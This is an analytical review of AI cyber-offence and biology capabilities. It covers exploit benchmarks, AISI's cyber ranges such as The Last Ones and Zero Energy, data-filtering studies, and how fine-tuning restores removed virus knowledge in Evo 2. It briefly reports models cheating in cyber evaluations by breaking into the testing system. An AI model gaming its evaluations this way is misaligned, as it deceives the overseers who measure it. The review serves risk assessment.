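Opus 5 provides evidence that neither side had in April. Its rate of Firefox exploits rose from 8.8% to 52.4%, apparently without deliberate cyber training, so a spike in hacking skill is a less reliable sign of targeted training than Millidge supposed. But Opus 5 had a lower exploit rate than Mythos Preview (52.4% against 70.8%) despite scoring about four points higher on the general index. General ability, at least as that index measures it, therefore doesn't fully explain what Mythos Preview could do. Hacking practice or model size could explain the rest.

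Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was a large advance in finding vulnerabilities. Companies using it reported far more vulnerabilities than before, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from the model.

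Mythos Preview stood out at building exploits, which is also where Opus 5 falls short of the Mythos models. Everyday programming gives a model plenty of practice at finding mistakes in code but almost none at exploiting them, which makes Millidge's explanation more plausible. But building exploits also takes more steps than the rest of the work, so better general reliability would make the most difference there.

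Epoch AI also distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. The early checkpoint had almost certainly been through pretraining already, since it could carry out long tasks, so a good part of the gain probably came from post-training. Millidge's account predicts this, but the same would be true if the later post-training consisted of ordinary programming.

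#### GPT-5.3-Codex and the GPT-5.5 comparison

By contrast, OpenAI said in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (February 2026) that the model was the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI sells GPT-5.3-Codex for general programming, so by early 2026 at least one leading developer had given security training to a model it did not market as a cyber model.

This weakens the inference from GPT-5.5. The UK institute saw two companies' models reach the same level within weeks of each other and took it as a sign of general progress. But GPT-5.5 came out after GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI had little reason to drop a kind of training it had just introduced. If OpenAI kept that training, GPT-5.5 shows only that a model with hacking practice could match Mythos Preview.

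Another difference is that OpenAI described what it trained the model to do, whereas Anthropic described what it set out to produce with Mythos Preview. A developer could include some security exercises in a large mixture of programming tasks without aiming for a model that builds exploits. Anthropic later said that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks, which is a firmer statement because it is about the tasks themselves. A similar statement about Mythos Preview would answer Millidge more directly.

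#### What could decide it

The best evidence would come from post-training the same base model twice, once with cyber tasks and once without, and publishing both sets of scores. Anthropic could do this more cheaply with a smaller model. It could also publish the share of its reinforcement-learning tasks that involved security, or let an outside auditor confirm the figure. Test scores from successive checkpoints would help if they showed whether hacking ability rose along with programming ability or separately.

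Outsiders can test part of Millidge's view. He predicts that existing open-weight models, given similar training, could probably match Mythos Preview within a year, because Anthropic's advantage is its practice environments and examples, which take little computing power to recreate. The gpt-oss experiment is weak evidence against this, since it involved so little hacking practice. Millidge also says that a model must start with enough skill to get some successes, which gpt-oss may have lacked.

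Testing the idea requires comparing one open-weight model before and after a large amount of hacking practice. Waiting to see whether open-weight models catch up would not test it, because they could catch up through general progress.

### Removing the subject from pretraining data

Even if Anthropic withheld all training on hacking tasks from Opus 5, the model's training data included text about hacking. Other researchers have removed text about a dangerous subject from the training data, mostly in biology, where a dangerous project depends more on specific knowledge and a filter can find much of the relevant text.

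*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the most thorough of these experiments. They pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about hazardous biology. They flagged documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

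The filtered models largely resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few dozen steps. Filtered models are harder to retrain because they have to learn the subject from the beginning, whereas a little training can bring out knowledge that a model has only learned to withhold.

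Three hundred million tokens is fairly little for specialised training. Cisco trained its small security model on just over 5 billion tokens of cybersecurity text, about 17 times as much. A well-funded group with enough documents could use far more tokens than O'Brien and colleagues did, although billions of tokens would be much harder to collect on a subject as narrow as biological threats than on cybersecurity.

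Filtering gave weaker protection when O'Brien and colleagues supplied the missing information in the prompt, because the models could then use it to answer questions. The researchers point out that a search tool could supply information in the same way, and they recommend filtering as one safeguard among several.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a model on the rest. The model scored 30.8% on a test of harmful knowledge, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering reduced accuracy above chance by about a third, with no clear loss on harmless subjects.

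This effect is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model scored only 9 points above chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge for filtering to remove. That makes it hard to predict how filtering would affect a stronger model.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The Arc Institute and its collaborators trained Evo 2 (2025), a specialised biological design tool with up to 40 billion parameters, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. As a precaution, they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

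The exclusion worked on the model as released. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of human viruses and little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect those viruses' proteins. Training on a vast range of other genomes, including those of viruses that infect bacteria, did not make up for the excluded genomes. This is the clearest case so far of broad training failing to produce a hazardous skill, and it fits the expectation that general progress carries over less well when the relevant knowledge is in biological data.

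But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so others can train it on the data its developers left out. Black and colleagues tested whether the exclusion would last in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) by training the model further on viruses that infect humans. It then predicted the sequences of such viruses better than before, including viruses that were not in the added data. It also became slightly better at recognising which variants of a virus escape the immune system, but it scored only 0.6 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

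*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that further training quickly restored some of the ability that Evo 2's data exclusion was meant to remove. Even before that training, the model seemed to contain some useful information about viruses. The exclusion therefore limits casual users much more than specialists who have the missing sequences and know how to train a model.

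This result is much less durable than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, possibly because the two models had to relearn different kinds of information. All genomes use the same genetic code and share many patterns, so Evo 2 had already learned most of what it needed to model a new virus. The facts that O'Brien and colleagues removed are more separate from one another, and knowledge of ordinary biology doesn't provide them.

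### Whether the results carry over to stronger models

A model of 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards and poor at research, so it answers a question about hazardous biology mainly when it has memorized the fact. A much stronger model can also look the fact up or infer it from related facts that the filter did not remove.

The more immediate problem is that a model can look up information withheld from its training. Wallace and colleagues raised gpt-oss's biology scores without restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out, partly by letting the model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues had found that a small model could use information supplied in its prompt, and gpt-oss could find some of that information itself.

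It is harder to test whether a model can work out the withheld information for itself. A filter can remove documents, but removing every fact from which a good chemist or biologist could reconstruct their contents would ruin the model for ordinary science. The better a model reasons, the more it can reconstruct. Some knowledge is hard to reconstruct, such as the result of an experiment that could have gone either way or a technique that someone discovered by accident. Filtering should stay effective longer for that kind of knowledge than for whatever follows from textbook principles.

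Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models, at least as a way of stopping them from memorising a subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material and trained models of several sizes. Filtering hindered the larger models more. For the largest, reaching a given level of performance on medical text would take about 7,000 times as much computing power with the filtered data as with the full data. But that model had under 2 billion parameters, and the experiment measured how well the models learned medicine from their training data, not what they could do with a search engine or several hours to think.

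A filter of this kind would be hard to apply in cybersecurity. Models learn to write good software from much of the same material that explains how software breaks, so removing it would probably make a model worse at programming. That may be why Anthropic withheld exercises from Opus 5 instead of text. The Opus 5 results suggest that general skill can replace a lot of missing practice, but they can't show whether it could replace missing knowledge, because Opus 5 had that knowledge.

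To measure the effect of withholding data at the scale of Opus 5, a developer would need to train two models of that size, one without the hazardous subject in its pretraining data, and test both with and without search tools. The result would be most useful for closed models, because their developers control the search tool and can block the same material there. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a library that contains the material.

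## Cyber tests repeated on successive releases by the UK AI Security Institute

Most of the scores compared so far come from the companies that sell the models, and the test conditions kept changing. GPT-5.5's score on ExploitGym nearly doubled between May and June 2026, although the model was the same. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids much of this problem because it has no model to sell and gives successive models from several companies the same tasks under the same limits. If a new model does better on those tasks than an old one, it is probably better at hacking.

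The scores don't show why a new release is better, because it usually differs from the last one in size, data and post-training at once, and the institute controls none of these. At least one leading model had received security training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) lists GPT-5.3-Codex among the strongest cyber models of February 2026, and OpenAI had directly trained that model to identify software vulnerabilities.

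### From success rates to time horizons

The institute's narrow suite contains about 95 tasks. In each one, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system, as in the capture-the-flag challenges that OpenAI gave to gpt-oss. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. People with a technical background but little security experience, such as data analysts, can typically solve the easiest ones. The hardest, called Expert tasks, typically require at least ten years' experience in the field. To compare new models with old ones, AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks, of which only eight are Expert tasks.

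The institute also converts its results into time horizons, which measure the length of a task by how long a human expert would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

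To find this length, researchers need to know how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software tasks, fits the S-shaped curve σ to its results:

success rate = σ(β(log *H*₅₀ − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *H*₅₀ is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon, *H*₈₀, satisfies

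log *H*₈₀ = log *H*₅₀ − (log 4)/β.

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model that completes half of all one-hour tasks then has odds of 2 to 1 on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80%) on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If β is the same for every model, the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated the same doubling time for both.

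Researchers can fit the curve only if the model fails some tasks. The institute therefore limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple software for using its tools. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon.

The token limit also affects the trend. AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger, whereas many earlier models soon stopped making progress however many tokens they had. A fixed limit therefore hides more of the newer models' ability, and the trend would probably be steeper without it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) confirms that raising the limits changes how fast the leading models appear to improve. But a model can also lengthen its horizon under the limit just by wasting fewer tokens, even if an earlier model could have done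 the same tasks with a bigger budget.

The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. The institute has timed only a few people on these six. If experts could finish them in half the stated time, a horizon that depended on them would also halve.

### The time-horizon trend

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the most capable models was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At that rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold a year. Both estimates use only a few models, so some of the change may be due to chance. But no single model accounts for the faster trend, since leaving out any one keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

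Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both estimates by a wide margin. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt under the same limit, and completed the sixth every time once the institute removed the limit.

Going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 8 hours takes almost five doublings, or nearly two years at 4.7 months each, but Mythos Preview came out about six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison exaggerates the jump somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, and completing six tasks doesn't establish an eight-hour horizon. However, Mythos Preview failed none of the longest tasks, so the suite can't be used to find the task length at which it would become unreliable. The institute could therefore tell that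 the two models were above the trend but not how far above. It also said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

Scores on the Expert tasks also rose sharply. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The scores below come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026).

| Model | Average success on Expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
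| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The gap between the top two models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, is within the margin of error. All four percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks, which would put GPT-5.5 ahead by three successes out of 105. The institute had earlier reported 73% for Mythos Preview, so that model's score changed between reports by more than its gap with GPT-5.5.

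The 20-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 is too large to dismiss in this way. Anthropic tried to limit Opus 4.7's hacking skill during training, but Opus 4.7 is also less capable in general, and the institute's scores don't show how much each factor contributed.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The narrow tasks each test one skill, but a real attack has many stages, so the institute builds cyber ranges to test whole attacks. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

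Both ranges are easier than well-defended real networks. The designers planted weaknesses that form a path to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. No defenders respond, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | Cooling Tower, completed attempts |
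|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones twice, while AISI later reported three completions.

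On Cooling Tower, both models got stuck in the office computers that lead to the industrial equipment, so their failure is weak evidence of how well they could attack the equipment itself.

The later version of Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint, was the first model to finish Cooling Tower. The institute pointed out that a developer can noticeably raise a model's capability without releasing a new model. The improvement on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because chance would produce a gap of at least three completions about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good.

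Within months, the leading models, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over The Last Ones, the simulated company network, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The test still separated weaker models from the leaders. When the institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, it did significantly worse than the latest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

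Completed attempts can overstate a model's skill if it took a shortcut. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats by breaking into the testing system does show hacking skill, but a different skill from the one the range is meant to measure.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which had taken five months to build. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate networks for corporate work, management and research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security.

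The designers gave the network stronger protections than The Last Ones has, such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated software that guards individual machines. The goal was to recover an administrator's credential from the research network, and the designers did not deliberately build in a way to reach it. The models received this goal but no hints.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
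|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) that an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models solved the simulation in every run they finished, so their results differ only in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much of each.

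A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so a perfect record doesn't show that a model always succeeds. But chance can't plausibly explain the difference between Astra's results and Sol's.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Engadget quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". According to the Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* (CursDeGuvernare, 2026), progress during the year was faster than the institute forecast, even though it kept revising its forecasts upwards.

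Sol and Astra differ much less on other tests than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from zero to 11 out of 11. On ExploitGym, for example, Astra scored 12.1 points higher. As in the ten-step attack described earlier, a moderate improvement on each step can greatly increase the rate of completed attacks. Sol may also have lacked an essential ability. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that the institute had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

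#### How far the result extends to real networks

A misconfigured router gave the models more access than the institute intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login credentials. The result therefore applies to attacks that start inside a network. The institute plans to test later versions of the range from both inside and outside the network.

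The institute also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same behaviour from the public versions. An attacker would first have to bypass the safeguards or obtain a version without them.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond. Runs of 15 or 42 hours would give a real team a long time to notice the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying the results don't show that a model could evade a capable team.

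The institute had also turned off a group of Windows security features that isolate sensitive data such as passwords, because they worked poorly in its simulation. The machines lacked security updates released from September 2026 onward.

The simulated company was also smaller than a typical one, had no real users, and kept all its systems on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. The NCSC noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones because it had no neglected old systems, which often give attackers an easy way in. Haigh thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided.

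The test may also understate what the models can do, because they worked offline. The institute expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

These caveats matter much more for judging how dangerous the models are in absolute terms than for comparing them. Sol presumably had the same head start and faced the same weakened protections, yet it failed every time. The Zero Energy results are therefore strong evidence of a large gain between model generations. They provide no evidence of a gain from specialisation, because OpenAI sells all three models as general ones.

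Irregular found that Astra could exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones, which is less alarming than the institute's result. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection, and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a fully hardened network would have.

### Whether hacking skill is a by-product

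After testing GPT-5.5, the institute suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The Decoder reported this conditional statement as a finding. GPT-5.5's results are weak evidence for the suggestion because OpenAI had already introduced security training with GPT-5.3-Codex.

The pattern of Mythos Preview's gains gives some support to the institute's suggestion. AISI described the model's gain on separate hacking tasks as continued improvement and its gain on multi-step attacks as significant. This pattern would appear if the model had mainly become better at long tasks, a skill that programming and office work also teach. But it would also appear if the model had become slightly better at every hacking step, because small gains multiply over a 32-step attack.

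When a model stalls partway through a cyber range, AISI says, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan. When a later model gets past the same point, it is equally hard to know which of the two improved.

Irregular, another outside tester, drew a broader conclusion from similar data. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports results on private challenges designed to avoid overlap with public ones. Leading models scored near zero on the hardest group until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to better reasoning, better-curated training data and better supporting software. The better-curated data might include more security material, in which case the skill would come partly from specialised training. Irregular doesn't control what developers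 train on either, so its explanation is also a judgement.

The institute's tests are better evidence of cause when a developer has disclosed how it trained a model. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the Mythos models on the institute's ranges, and Anthropic says that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. This result supports the by-product explanation better than GPT-5.5's does, though the inference relies on Anthropic's account of the training.

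### The comparison with METR's software tasks

If hacking skill is a by-product of general progress in coding and autonomy, it should grow about as fast as software skill. To check this, the institute used METR's data to estimate the doubling time of the 80% time horizon for software tasks since late 2024. It found 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Its estimate for cyber tasks before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 when it left out one model at a time.

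If software horizons had doubled every four months while cyber horizons barely moved, the by-product explanation would have failed this test, because general coding skill would evidently not have been enough. The actual doubling times are close, but even a small difference compounds. Over two years, a doubling time of 4.2 months multiplies the horizon by about 52, and one of 4.7 months by about 34.

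Software and hacking skills could also grow at a similar pace without either helping the other, if developers expanded their practice tasks for both at a similar rate. Developers can easily create these tasks because programs can check success in both fields.

Even with equal doubling times, models can be better at one kind of work than the other. For example, a model might complete four-hour software tasks as reliably as half-hour hacking tasks. If both horizons then doubled every four months, the software horizon would always be eight times as long. The test also provides little evidence about biology, because hacking and programming have much more in common with each other than either has with laboratory work.

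A difference in pace between hacking and software would be better evidence about training. If a model jumped ahead in hacking but stayed on the trend for software, we would suspect specialised practice. Mythos Preview far exceeded the cyber trend, while adding it to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. But a single model has little effect on a trend fitted to many, so this small change doesn't show that Mythos Preview stayed on the software trend. Leaving any one model out of the cyber data also changed the cyber doubling time by no more than about half a month. A fair comparison would measure how far Mythos Preview stood above each trend, and the institute can't do this for hacking until it has longer tasks that the model sometimes fails.

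## Biology: trials with people and comparisons with specialist tools

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) argued that two kinds of AI system pose different biological risks. Language models could let more people cause harm, because they make existing knowledge easier to find and apply. Biological design tools could make the worst possible harm more severe, because they could help skilled groups create agents more dangerous than natural ones. Used together, the two might let many more people cause this more severe harm.

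A language model produces explanations, plans or code, while a design tool, trained on biological data instead of text, produces new sequences, structures or predictions of how a molecule will behave. Anyone can question a language model in ordinary words, but someone using a design tool usually has to install it, prepare the input and decide which results to test in the laboratory.

Design tools can already do things that written advice can't. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers used Evo 2 and an earlier version to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses were viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet shown experimentally that a new human pathogen designed by AI works.

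In cybersecurity, general and specialised models attempt the same tasks, so one benchmark can score both. In biology, a chatbot and a protein-design tool produce different things, so a general model could approach specialised capability either by learning to do the tool's job itself or by learning to operate the tool as well as a human specialist does. Sandbrink expected language models to give people plain-language access to design tools, and thought they might eventually design better than the tools do. Leaving biological data out of a general model's training might stop it from doing the tool's job, but not from running a tool that somebody else trained.

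### What general models know

General models beat experts on some written questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology, such as why an experiment failed, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the experts' score on the 107 text-only questions as 21.1%, so the images in the other questions don't seem to explain their low score.

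The test compares general models with human specialists because a protein-design tool couldn't answer its questions. It measures only part of a virologist's work, leaving out things a virologist can do at the bench, such as looking at the cells, repeating a step or asking a colleague.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how biological knowledge has changed across model releases by giving the same 1,938 multiple-choice biology questions to 12 commercial models that came out between March 2023 and August 2026. Guessing would score 25%.

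| Family | Biology score, older models first |
|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo 66.6%, GPT-4o 68.9%, GPT-5.4 86.7%, GPT-5.5 88.2% |
| Claude | Claude 3 Haiku 72.1%, Opus 4 78.2%, Opus 4.5 84.7%, Opus 4.8 78.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3 81.8%, V4-Flash 83.3%, V4-Pro 84.6% |
| Kimi | K3 86.5% |

Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.5, the share of wrong answers fell by nearly two-thirds, from 33.4% to 11.8%. The Claude scores rose and then fell, and the 6.3-point drop from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 is too large to attribute to chance. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.5 in chemistry, so the drop was specific to biology. Anthropic's training or safeguards for biology may have lowered the score. The comparison among Claude models is also rough because Haiku is a smaller kind of model than Opus.

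Most of the questions cover ordinary science, including some from Chinese college-entrance exams, and only 39 of the biology questions concern a specific hazard. The scores therefore mainly measure the background knowledge that a dangerous project would require. When Jin and colleagues ranked the models on only the 304 hazard-specific questions, most of which are in chemistry, the ranking hardly changed (correlation 0.93) and scores fell by an average of 3.8 points. This fits Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that hazardous knowledge rises with general capability. Jin and colleagues tested no specialised model, so their scores show that general models are improving but not how far they remain behind specialised ones.

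### Life-science versions of general models

OpenAI sells life-science versions of its general models to approved organisations, as it does with its cyber versions. It launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 and updated it in June. OpenAI built the updated version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, so comparing the two gives one measure of the specialisation gain in biology.

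The table gives OpenAI's scores as reported by IT Brief Australia and, for LifeSciBench, by the website LabCritics in *LifeSciBench*. The last column shows how much the extra training multiplied the odds of success.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench (research tasks written by scientists) | 25.7% | 36.1% | 1.63 |
| LabWorkBench (practical laboratory problems) | 55.8% | 63.2% | 1.36 |
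| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 25.1% | 27.5% | 1.13 |
| GeneBench (genomics and quantitative biology) | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.08 |

The gains are about the same size as those of OpenAI's cyber versions on ExploitGym, where the extra training multiplied the odds of success by 1.1 to 1.9. The LifeSciBench gain is very unlikely to be chance, because the benchmark has 750 tasks, but OpenAI built the benchmark and ran the tests itself. On GeneBench, the specialised model was only slightly more accurate but used 31% fewer tokens, so the training may have made it more efficient without teaching it much new biology.

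As with the cyber versions, greater willingness to answer could explain part of the gain. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, which GPT-5.5 sometimes refuses. The extra training did not improve the model's hacking ability, which OpenAI found to be at or below GPT-5.5's level.

The April version of GPT-Rosalind had a smaller lead over the general model of its time, GPT-5.4. The Decoder reports that GPT-Rosalind scored 75.1% on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%. On LABBench2, which covers a range of research tasks, OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind did better on 6 of the 11 tasks. It improved most on designing the materials for molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA.

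The biology equivalent of GPT-6 Astra overtaking GPT-5.6-Cyber would be Astra beating GPT-Rosalind's 36.1% on LifeSciBench. This result would show that a general model had overtaken a specialised language model, but not that general models were catching up with design tools.

### General models against purpose-built ones

There is less evidence on whether language models can do the work of design tools. One test asked the April version of GPT-Rosalind to predict how RNA sequences would behave and then generate new ones. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* reports that it ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at prediction and around the 84th at generation. A language model can therefore do some work with raw sequences very well by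 human standards. But human experts are a weak comparison, because people use design tools to find patterns they can't see unaided.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) compares general models with a purpose-built one on a harmless research task. In a CRISPR screen, biologists disable many genes to find the few that have a certain effect on a cell. Testing every gene is expensive, so they work in rounds, using the results of each round to choose the genes for the next. Both language models and AssayFormer, a model trained specifically for this task, can choose the genes.

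Every language model in the study did worse when the researchers hid which genes had produced a result in earlier rounds, so the general models had been learning from the experiment and not just repeating what they had read about genes. But AssayFormer, the purpose-built model, still made better use of the results. The best setup used a language model to choose the early genes and AssayFormer to choose the later ones. This makes sense if broad reading helps most before there is any data and specialised training helps more once data arrives.

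This result supports the earlier prediction that general models would take longer to catch up in biology, but it covers only one task. Developers are starting to test language models on more of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists predicting a protein's function among its risk tests, along with written questions on laboratory troubleshooting.

### Operating the design tools

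A general model doesn't need to match a design tool if it can run one. Many of the tools are easy to get. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 leading tools in detail and classified some as potentially dangerous, of which 61.5% were fully open source.

SecureBio, the non-profit that tested gpt-oss, built a benchmark of this skill. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 general models on a project to redesign a viral protein with existing design tools. They withheld the name of the virus and the property to be changed. One task was to plan the whole project, and eight more tested separate parts of it. Each model tried each task ten times and received a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

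Eleven experts in protein design attempted three of the tasks without AI help. They had one hour to write the plan, four hours to generate designs and two hours to select the best ones. The table shows average scores for the experts and for the two strongest models.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Finding and preparing data (two tasks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
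| Choosing suitable tools (two tasks) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Judging which parts of the protein must stay the same | 0.48 | 0.55 | Not tested |
| Devising a design strategy | 0.20 | 0.30 | Not tested |
| Generating designs with a tool | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Selecting the best designs | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The models did best at finding information and choosing tools, and roughly matched the experts at running a tool. They did much worse when they had to combine biological theory with evidence about a particular protein. The best models were better at generating designs than experts who were new to such tools (who scored 0.72), but not as good as experts who had used them before (0.94).

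A model can score high on most tasks and still have a low chance of completing the whole project. Cai and colleagues estimate this chance by multiplying the rates at which a model gets a perfect score on each of the eight tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's rates on the four hardest tasks are 30%, 30%, 50% and 60%, which give it a chance of about 2.7%. Gains on individual tasks compound, as they did in the ten-step attack, so raising its rate on each of the two tasks that require biological judgement from 30% to 90% would raise the chance to about 24%, even if it handled the tools no better.

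The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 averaged only 0.29 and 0.48 at generating designs, largely for a reason unrelated to biology: they often stopped before using the tool. In the runs where they kept going, they averaged 0.97 and 0.96, though there seem to have been only about three and five such runs. gpt-oss lost points in its hacking tests for similar reasons. Better persistence, which developers train for in ordinary programming, would therefore also improve a model's use of biological tools.

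The results probably understate what general models could do at the time. Seven of the 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused every task, and Opus 4.5 is more capable than Claude Sonnet 4. On the other hand, the researchers installed the tools in advance and corrected the model by giving it the right answers from earlier steps. They also judged the designs by computer and never made the proteins, so a high score doesn't mean a design would work.

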